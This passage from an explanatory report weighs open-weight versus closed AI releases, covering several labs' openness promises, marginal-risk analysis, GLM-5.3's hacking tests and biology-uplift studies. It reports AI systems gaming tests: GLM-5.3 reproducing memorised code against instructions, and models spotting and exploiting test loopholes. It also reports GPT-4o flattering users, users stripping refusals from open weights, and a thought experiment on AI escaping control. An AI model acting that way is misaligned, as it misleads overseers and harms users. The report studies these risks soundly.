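Meta also had strong commercial reasons. It expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion the year before, and The Decoder observed that this spending would have to start paying for itself. Meta also now had a model it could plausibly sell. Muse Spark scored 52 on a composite index of tests, The Decoder reported, against 18 and 13 for the two Llama 4 models. *Life After Llama* interprets the API preview as an attempt to win business customers from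 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Wang's reason may well be sincere, since a model that can help with biology is the standard example of one developers should be slow to publish. But Bloomberg's sources had linked the closed release to sales four months before the launch. Both reasons favoured a closed release, so we cannot tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

Closing the model did Meta some harm. ABP Live's *Meta's New AI Is Inside Facebook, Instagram & WhatsApp* quotes Rob May, who runs the AI start-up Neurometric, as saying that the AI community "largely ignores Meta at this point". He blamed this mostly on the lack of access to Muse Spark. That is one executive's impression, and the model also trailed its competitors in coding, so developers might have ignored it anyway.

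On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg changed course again. In a third letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta published Muse Glimmer's 30 billion weights under an Apache 2.0 licence the same day. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, describes the model as lightweight and able to run on a personal computer.

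Meta also said it would open a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It released Muse Spark Open a little over nine weeks later. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* gives the release date as 15 October and the model's size as 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active at a time. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) confirms that the model is based on version 1.2, so Meta kept this promise, though rather slowly.

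AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reported that Meta had announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days before that release. Both are closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. In 2024, by contrast, Meta published its largest Llama model at the time.

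The timing of the release could be consistent with either Wang's safety reason or a commercial motive. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* explains that Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse without outside filters. If that training works, Meta could have been right both to hold the weights back in April and to publish them in October. But Meta published them in the same week that Muse Spark stopped being its best model, which is when a company that cared only about sales would have done so.

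Zuckerberg's third letter is hard to reconcile with this policy. He wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be leading AI labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". He could reply that Meta does not keep Wonder for itself because it offers the model to customers through an API, but OpenAI and Anthropic could say the same of most of their closed models.

Readers also learn less about Meta's motives from this letter than from the 2024 one. PPC Land counted 16 uses of "open source" and 23 of "balance of power" in the letter's 6,542 words, and found no mention of advertising. In 2024 readers could see which business conditions supported Meta's openness and watch for changes in them. The arguments in the 2026 letter are mainly about freedom and the distribution of power, and they would apply just as well to Wonder. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another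 reboot* (2026) takes the more cynical view that the open models are a new start for a struggling AI strategy.

### Mistral

Three French researchers, formerly at Google DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI* gives the company's mission as making the most advanced AI "more accessible and customizable", and adds that Mistral has combined downloadable weights with paid services. Mistral released its first model under an Apache 2.0 licence in September 2023, and the model made the company well known.

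Mistral began withholding the weights of some models within a year. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large, its strongest model, only as a paid service, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day. It published the weights of Large 2 that July, but only for research and other non-commercial use. In May 2025 it again kept a leading model, Medium 3, closed.

Mistral AI then became more open. In December 2025 it released Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights that it called its most capable to date, under Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) presents another Apache release, in March, as "continuing our commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI". That commitment had not been continuous, since Mistral did not release Mistral Large or Medium 3 under an open licence. The European Open Source AI Index accused Mistral of open-washing over Large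 3, because the company called the model open source while withholding the training data.

Mistral's most precise promise was about Large 4. It made a preview available through its API on 6 October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. It met that deadline, publishing them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. This was two days after the date expected in some reports.

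The licence for Large 4 is stricter than the one for Large 3. Companies may fine-tune the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Mistral can therefore give away a model of about a trillion weights and still collect fees from customers who don't want to run it themselves, or license another company to serve them.

Openness has not kept investors away from Mistral, which raised three billion euros in September at a valuation of more than 21 billion. Mistral also sells closed models, cloud services and customisation, so nobody can say how much of that investment was due to its open models. Openness most plausibly helps it win customers who want to run a European model on their own hardware, which they cannot do through an API.

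### xAI

On 11 March 2024, less than two weeks after suing OpenAI for abandoning openness, Musk promised that xAI would open-source its Grok model that week. xAI kept the promise on time, publishing the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March under Apache 2.0. The model had 314 billion weights, and xAI released it without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The release made it harder for OpenAI to call Musk a hypocrite. xAI gave up little by releasing Grok-1, because it announced the successor, Grok-1.5, eleven days later.

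When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said the company would open each model once the next one was fully out. He said it would publish Grok 2 when Grok 3 was mature, probably within a few months. On 6 August he said it was high time to do so and that it would happen the following week. xAI released the weights on 23 August, several days later than he had said and about a year after Grok 2's launch.

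xAI had also made its terms stricter. It published Grok 2 under its own licence, which allows fine-tuning the model but forbids using it or its outputs to train other general-purpose models. Musk called the release open source, but that restriction means the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Under Musk's rule, xAI should have released Grok 3 openly soon after it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. In August he instead promised to do so in about six months, which meant February 2026, and xAI does not appear to have met that date.

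A model a year or more old is still useful to researchers, who can study how it behaves and test methods on it, but it is much less useful to a business that could download a better one elsewhere. Even if xAI had kept its rule, the rule would have protected the company's sales and limited what the public received.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made one of the broadest promises. In July 2024 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr asked him whether DeepSeek would close its models, as OpenAI and Mistral had done. He said it would not. He argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate. He also said that DeepSeek lost little by publishing and earned respect, which helped it attract talented people. OpenAI had also used openness to recruit in its early years, but Liang did not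 describe DeepSeek's openness as temporary.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence. R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had begun selling the previous autumn, and DeepSeek's app briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The company has continued to use permissive licences. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* notes that cloud companies can host DeepSeek's models and charge for access, whatever their revenue.

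DeepSeek gives its competitors the right to sell its models. It can do this partly because it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early research without needing quick returns from the models. Open weights may also help DeepSeek reach users who wouldn't trust it with their data, even if those users pay it no fees. For example, a European bank that would never send its documents to a server in China might still run a Chinese model on its own computers.

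Alibaba has been more selective. In April 2025 it published Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion weights under Apache 2.0. That September it launched Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion weights, as a paid service with no download. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, so it can earn money when developers choose a free Qwen model and rent its servers to run it. It can also sell those customers access to the closed flagship.

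Both companies have profited from the general reputation of Chinese open models. Even Mistral, in its documentation for Large 4, claims first place only among Western open-weight models and acknowledges that Chinese ones score higher. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test on which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85, but it did better than K3 at choosing and using tools.

### Developers that publish everything

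Ai2 and the Swiss consortium publish the weights, the training code and the data, or the tools to rebuild it.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014, and his money has supported it since. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised another $152 million for open models to support scientific research. Ai2 released Olmo 3 that November in two versions, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It published the training text, the code and copies of the model from each stage of training. In Ai2's own tests, the larger version came close to an Alibaba model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text.

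The Swiss model is called Apertus, Latin for "open". Two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Taxpayers fund all three institutions. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights and learned from text in more than a thousand languages. Its makers left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even text collected before the owners objected. That rule reduced the amount of text they could use, and few commercial developers would accept it.

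These models are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus and more than 80 times as many as the larger Olmo 3. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but both developers mostly compare their models with others of similar size, and at its release Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 from the year before. The models are among the best choices for a researcher who wants to trace an answer back to the training data, but not for a company that wants the best available programming assistant.

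Neither developer can be sure of keeping its staff and funding. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March 2026 and reportedly moved to Microsoft with several senior researchers. Companies can pay such people far more than a non-profit can, and Ai2 has no product that would sell better if its models improved. Apertus depends on public budgets and on time on a supercomputer that other scientists also need. But if either project stopped, another group could continue the work using its published data and code.

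### Is it being behind, or having something to sell?

A common theory is that companies open their models when they are behind or make their money from something else, and close them when the model becomes the product. The table shows how well this theory fits the releases described above. "Behind" means behind the best closed models at the time, and this judgement is approximate.

| Model | Behind the leaders? | Did the developer sell access? | Could people download it at launch? |
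|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | slightly | no | yes |
| Muse Spark (Meta, 2026) | yes | preparing to | no |
| Mistral Large (2024) | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | yes | yes | yes |
| Grok 2 (xAI, 2024) | slightly | yes | no |
| R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | slightly | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, 2025) | slightly | yes | no |
| Olmo 3 and Apertus (2025) | far | no | yes |

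Being behind explains very little about whether a developer opens its models, because every developer in the table was behind and half of them kept their models closed. Meta is the clearest example, since it trailed OpenAI and Google both when it opened Llama 3.1 and when it closed Muse Spark. None of these companies has published the weights of a language model that was clearly the best in the world, so being behind may be necessary for opening a flagship model, but it isn't enough.

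Whether a developer sells access to its models is a better predictor of whether it publishes their weights. The developers that did not sell access published their weights every time. Of the six models whose developers sold access or were preparing to, four were closed. This is a small sample of well-known cases, but OpenAI's history fits the same pattern, since it stopped publishing its main language models when it began to sell access to them.

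Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek's R1 don't fit this pattern well, because both companies sold access to models that they also gave away. DeepSeek could afford to because it had another source of money, and Mistral had customers who wanted to run models themselves and would pay for help doing so. Neither explanation would have been easy to predict. Mistral had the same kind of customers in February 2024, when it kept Mistral Large closed.

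In 2026, Meta and Mistral released models with limits on resale. Muse Spark Open's licence requires a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Meta before offering the model to others through an API. Mistral sets a similar condition for Large 4. A hospital can run either model on its own server for free, but a large cloud company needs permission to sell access to it. Both companies had released earlier or smaller models under Apache 2.0, which has no such condition, but tightened the terms for the models that competitors could most profitably resell. Because of these conditions, neither model seems to qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption.

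The promises also differed in how specific they were, which had little to do with business models. Developers mostly kept promises that named a finished model and a date. Grok-1 came out within the week and Large 4 by the end of October, as promised, while Muse Spark 1.2 was promised within weeks and took two months. Developers did worse with general commitments. Meta closed a flagship model less than two years after committing to open-source AI, and xAI fell behind its own rule with the first model it applied to. DeepSeek has so far kept a promise from Liang that was as general as Zuckerberg's, but he has not yet had to choose between that promise and a clear lead.

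## How much does releasing a model's weights add to the risk of misuse?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and Meta gave the same reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. To judge whether such fears justify keeping a model closed, we need to know how much more harm people would do if its weights were released. Researchers can measure part of this, mainly what a model can do in tests, but they have to infer the rest, such as how many criminals would use the model and how many of their attacks would succeed.

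### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model runs every request on its own servers, so it can look for signs of misuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. It can also repair the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models from 2025. People download that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not have reversed its release.

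Once people run their own copies, the developer loses all these controls. It can release filters with the model, but users can switch them off. Users can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and share the altered copy with others who could not have made it themselves.

People can misuse closed models too, by finding wordings that get past the refusals. But a closed model's developer can notice the attempts and respond.

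Some of the added risk involves no ill will. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests. A developer can label the pictures and text its own servers produce as AI-generated, but it can't make people who run their own copies of the model keep the labels.

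The clearest recorded harm comes from image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Less harm has been documented from language models. People have altered thousands of them to disable safeguards and have tuned some specifically for malicious tasks. This shows that there is demand for such models, but researchers struggle to find out what people have done with them because nobody monitors the copies.

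### Marginal risk in six steps

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to organise the evidence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask about marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little if the same explanation is in every library. Their framework has six steps:

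1. Identify the threat: who might misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm these people can already do with search engines, other software and closed models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or the software updates that repair security flaws.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the existing risk, given those defences.
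5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against whatever it adds.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues compared earlier studies with these steps and found that most had covered only some of them. For example, a study might show that a model could help with something harmful without checking whether a search engine would have helped just as much. They also assessed the automated search for software flaws as an example, and judged its marginal risk to be low in 2024 because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the same models. That judgement needs to be made again for much stronger models.

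The framework can mislead when several developers release similar models. If two equally capable models come out in the same week, each developer can truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing, although together they may have added a great deal. The existing risk in step 2 also rises with every release, so a series of releases can end in a dangerous model even if each adds little risk over the one before. A single developer can reasonably take its rivals' plans as given, but a government writing a rule for all of them should compare the releases with a world in which nobody publishes such a model.

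Governments that act early on AI risks may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Waiting is riskier with open weights than with closed ones because nobody can recall open weights if later evidence shows they are dangerous.

### A calculation with invented numbers

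Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is deciding whether to release the weights of a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Criminals cause $50 million of damage a month with the tools they already have and would cause $60 million with the model, so the extra harm is $10 million a month. Defenders who use the model to find and repair flaws would prevent $4 million of damage a month that they could not otherwise prevent. Another developer will publish an equally capable model in five months, after which both the extra harm and the defenders' gain would have happened anyway. The release therefore adds (10 − 4) × 5 = $30 million of net harm.

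| Invented case (millions of dollars) | Extra harm a month | Defenders' gain a month | Months until an equal model | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 4 | 5 | 30 |
| An equal model arrives sooner | 10 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Defenders gain more | 10 | 12 | 5 | −10 |
| Two-week delay, nobody uses the time | 10 | 4 | 4.5 | 27 |
| Two-week delay, defenders repair flaws | 8 | 4 | 4.5 | 18 |

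An "equal" model has to be equally useful to a criminal. A closed model with good safeguards doesn't count, however capable it is.

How much a delay helps depends heavily on who has the model in the meantime. In this example, a two-week delay that nobody uses saves $3 million, because it only shortens the period in which the release makes a difference. If defenders spend the two weeks repairing flaws they find with the model, the extra harm is also lower in every later month, and the delay saves $12 million.

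The result is much less stable when the threat is a rare disaster. If each month the release also created a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $20 billion, that alone would add $20 million a month on average and outweigh everything else in the table. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so for biological weapons the answer depends mostly on the assumptions in step 6.

### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

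Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

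The delay was only three days longer than Moonshot's delay between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. Z.ai's innovation was to give the model to defenders during the delay and to say why.

Reports of the licence terms differ. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, under the permissive MIT licence. Trending Topics, a technology news site, reported terms that include a security review. A review might influence companies that have a reputation to protect, but a criminal would ignore it, so the difference affects law-abiding users more than it affects the risk of misuse.

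Z.ai described the model's hacking ability as "emergent", and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says it "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by having it practise on security tasks. Both accounts can be true, since training can work better than planned.

The model card also says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, and that all its gains come from later training. A wealthy and skilled group could therefore have tried to build something similar from the June weights, which slightly lowers the marginal risk from such groups due to the August release. But it also means that a developer judging the risk of publishing weights has to consider what further training could add, as well as what the model can do on the day of release.

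### What the tests measured

Security researchers distinguish a vulnerability, which is a flaw an attacker could use, from an exploit, which is code that uses it. Finding a vulnerability is often easier than building an exploit for it. Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could also build exploits and compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders.

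*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, in a test based on flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The gap is small enough to be chance, so the test does not show which model is better. The article also reports that in a harder test, Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's behaviour in 4 of 100 tasks. Neither GLM-5.2 nor the older Claude Opus 4.6 managed any of these tasks.

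*Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) points out that Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open ones as dangerous. This is a reason to look for other tests, and two independent ones support Anthropic's broad finding.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic published its own results. Kumari reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then and put it about four months behind the leading US models on a combination of tests. Some of those US models were available only to vetted users.

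Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each requiring a chain of dependent steps across a network. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* adds that another leading closed model completed twelve of twelve. The scenarios differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gap is too wide to call the models equal.

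These results are consistent if GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as the spring's best closed models at single tasks but clearly worse at long attacks. Breaking into a company usually requires a long attack, though a skilled attacker could plan it and leave the single tasks to the model.

Irregular also found that, in a test of finding flaws in open-source programs, the model had partly memorised the original code. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed, but it would not have this advantage with a company's private software. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation probably inflates the absolute scores on such tests more than it distorts the comparison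 between models.

### From a working exploit to a victim

Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". The tests did not measure this increase, because they took place in controlled settings with no real victims. The conclusion therefore depends on assumptions about who attackers are and what they could already do.

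The best argument that releasing weights adds to the risk of misuse is cost. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a researcher gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 in API fees and 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. If a criminal group could repeat this, it could attempt many more attacks with the same staff. But the researcher was a professional who knew what to ask for and could recognise success, and we can't tell from a single case how often such attempts fail.

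Attackers also had alternatives before August. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as advanced models such as Mythos without using those models. The security firm Aisle claimed that its AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests, though Aisle sells that system. Both points mostly concern finding flaws rather than the cost of exploiting them, where GLM-5.3 improved most.

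Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning them takes many expensive chips. This applies to people who run a model themselves. Others can rent it from a hosting company for a few dollars, and under an MIT licence Z.ai could not choose which companies offer it. Hosts can monitor their customers, but nothing ensures that every host will.

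Defenders also benefit. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai says it used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some about forty years old. The company also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with the model, according to an article reposted by traeai.

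Finding a vulnerability protects people only after someone reports and repairs it. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the findings by 18 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), a blog post by the software company noze. The post credits the findings to a programme with several participants, not to the model alone. Large counts of this kind can also fall once the results are checked. The post cites earlier research with one of the same benchmarks, in which 759 program crashes led to only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities.

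Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast organisations install software fixes, and none of the tests measured that. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. Securing systems would be good advice even if releases could be controlled, but it takes years, and in the meantime a hospital with old software gains nothing from a model it has no staff to use.

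Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings. But three of its employees helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which appeared in November and acknowledges that open-weight developers can no longer observe misuse and that people can remove safety features.

The measurements support the claim that GLM-5.3 made widely available an ability to build exploits that only a small group of vetted users had in April, but they can't be used to estimate the extra harm. My invented figure of $10 million a month could be a hundred times too high or too low and still be consistent with every test.

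### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. The result depends on which tests and closed models they use. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) that the gap in general ability was about three months. Casper and colleagues cite earlier estimates of six to twelve months.

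Open models seem to be closing the gap with closed models in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with older closed models. It performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on narrow tasks, and like Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, on longer simulated attacks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, but matched its general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

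A short lag weakens the case for keeping any one model closed, because others will probably publish something similar soon. GLM-5.2 led the open models in June. Six weeks after it came out, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was better at hacking in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.3 followed about a month later. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, another developer might soon have released an equally capable model.

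But a short lag also leaves defenders little time. When a closed developer finds that its new model can build exploits, it can give the model to the maintainers of important software first. They might fix most of the flaws they find with it if the lag is ten months, but may only make a start if it is four. Open developers could then give them valuable extra time by delaying release for another month or two.

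The "months until an equal model" in the calculation above run from an open model's release to the next equal model that a criminal could use just as freely. People sometimes use the lag instead, which is the time between a closed model's release and that of the open model that matches it. If closed developers' safeguards work, an open model that is four months behind still gives criminals capabilities they could not use before. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models withstood the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3, although this was Anthropic's test of its own product.

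### Biology: written tests and a real laboratory

Biological weapons could kill far more people than a typical cyberattack, and there are no monthly damage figures to start from. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This does not show that the models would give such help. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 tested for the danger more directly.

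Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI trained copies of the model further to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking, the two areas of greatest concern. It then compared these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with other developers' open-weight models.

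Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would add little risk beyond that of the models people could already download.

Testing an altered model was clearly better than testing only the version its developer ships, since people who misuse a model can alter it too. But the "worst case" was only the worst that OpenAI's own team achieved with the methods and computing power it used in 2025. Other people will have the same weights for years and can apply better methods as they appear. The tests were also problems on a computer, so they measured the altered model's knowledge and reasoning, not what a person could do in a laboratory with its help. In addition, OpenAI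 was deciding on the release of its own model, though it published the results.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested people instead of models in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and the staff who judged the work did not know who was in which group.

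About 5% of the AI group (four people) and 7% of the internet group (five people) completed the core series of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

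This is the best evidence on whether AI models help novices in a laboratory, and it suggests that models from mid-2025 did not make them competent virologists. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and a 2.6-fold increase would matter a great deal. The trial also did not cover the stronger models of 2026, or trained biologists, who may know enough to use a model's advice well.

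The study also did not test what happens when a developer publishes weights. It compared AI with no AI, whereas the marginal risk of a release depends on what someone could do with the open model that they could not do with a closed model, a search engine or an older open model. If AI helped only a little, one more open model presumably helped even less. That inference is reasonable for 2025 but weak for any model that is much more capable.

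### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can undo whatever a developer adds to a model after its main training, the developer could instead try not to teach the model dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without the texts most relevant to biological threats. The models trained on the filtered data knew much less about biological threats and did about as well on unrelated tests.

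The researchers then trained the filtered models on text about the missing subject, to try to restore what filtering had removed. The models resisted as many as 300 million tokens of this training, and held up far better than models with safeguards that developers had added later. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it or that it finds with a search tool. Filtering may therefore be enough to stop a novice, but not someone who already has the documents.

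Casper and colleagues estimate that filtering takes less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. If a developer discovers after training that the filter missed something, it may have to train the whole model again. It is also uncertain how well filtering works for larger models, which may learn a subject from the few texts the filter misses.

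Other attempts to filter training data have worked less well. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. The results are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much data they removed. Filtering seems to work best for whole areas of science and poorly for general tendencies, such as a readiness to refuse harmful requests.

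Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training is much less promising for hacking. A programmer needs to understand how an attacker would use a flaw in order to repair it, so a model trained without that knowledge would also be worse at defence. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. Z.ai could have left out the practice tasks that made GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws, but defenders would have lost the benefit too.

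### Testing, delay and a framework for release

Testing before release matters more for open weights because the developer cannot recall them afterwards. The developer should also test altered copies of the model, as OpenAI did. Casper and colleagues also want more research on training methods that make a model harder to alter, but they warn that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so these methods can only increase the effort required.

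Tests can also miss dangers. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in tests. For example, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code to reach the right answer, although Irregular had told it not to. Anyone who checked only the answers would have misjudged both its skill and how well it followed instructions.

A delay lets developers watch how people use a model before anyone can download it. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases because the developer can still change the safeguards or cancel the release if it finds something unexpected. This works only if the developer is prepared to cancel. Z.ai announced the length of its delay before its partners had finished testing. A fixed date puts pressure on everyone to find that the model is safe enough.

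Tse and colleagues try to turn these measures into a procedure. Their framework, written by staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai, has six stages for developers, from identifying risks to governing them. It borrows two kinds of threshold from an earlier framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab: red lines, which are outcomes a developer must not accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. These thresholds cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. The new framework leaves loss of control out of its own list of risks because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

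To judge how close a model is to a line, a developer considers four things:

- where and how people will run the model
- who might misuse it
- what it enables them to do
- how well society could withstand the harm

The last item corresponds to the defences in Kapoor and colleagues' framework, and Tse and colleagues also weigh marginal risk at each stage. Their main addition is a rule that developers of open-weight models should leave a larger margin of safety by setting their warning levels lower for the same abilities. The developer of a closed model can tolerate somewhat more dangerous abilities because monitoring and restricted access will remove part of the risk, but an open-weight developer doesn't have this protection.

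The framework is voluntary, and one of the two organisations that wrote it sells the kind of model it covers, but outsiders can still use it to judge Z.ai's own releases. GLM-5.3 built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale even with monitoring. Under the rule that Z.ai's staff helped to write three months later, an open-weight model with that ability should have had precautions at least as strict as Anthropic's, and it is hard to see how a two-week delay would have been enough.

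## Can a closed developer serve the public benefit?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, because it thought the model was too good at hacking for general sale. A developer that acts this way can claim to serve the public by staying closed. The argument behind that claim predates models that can hack and began as a criticism of OpenAI.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

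The first prominent objection to OpenAI's plans came within a week of its launch in December 2015. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control, so she will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he would win from an even start because testing takes time. Dr. Good hopes the ablest researchers will join her team and give her a head start. But if she publishes her work along the way, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch the AI on, so openness lets "the most careless person in the world" determine how soon that happens.

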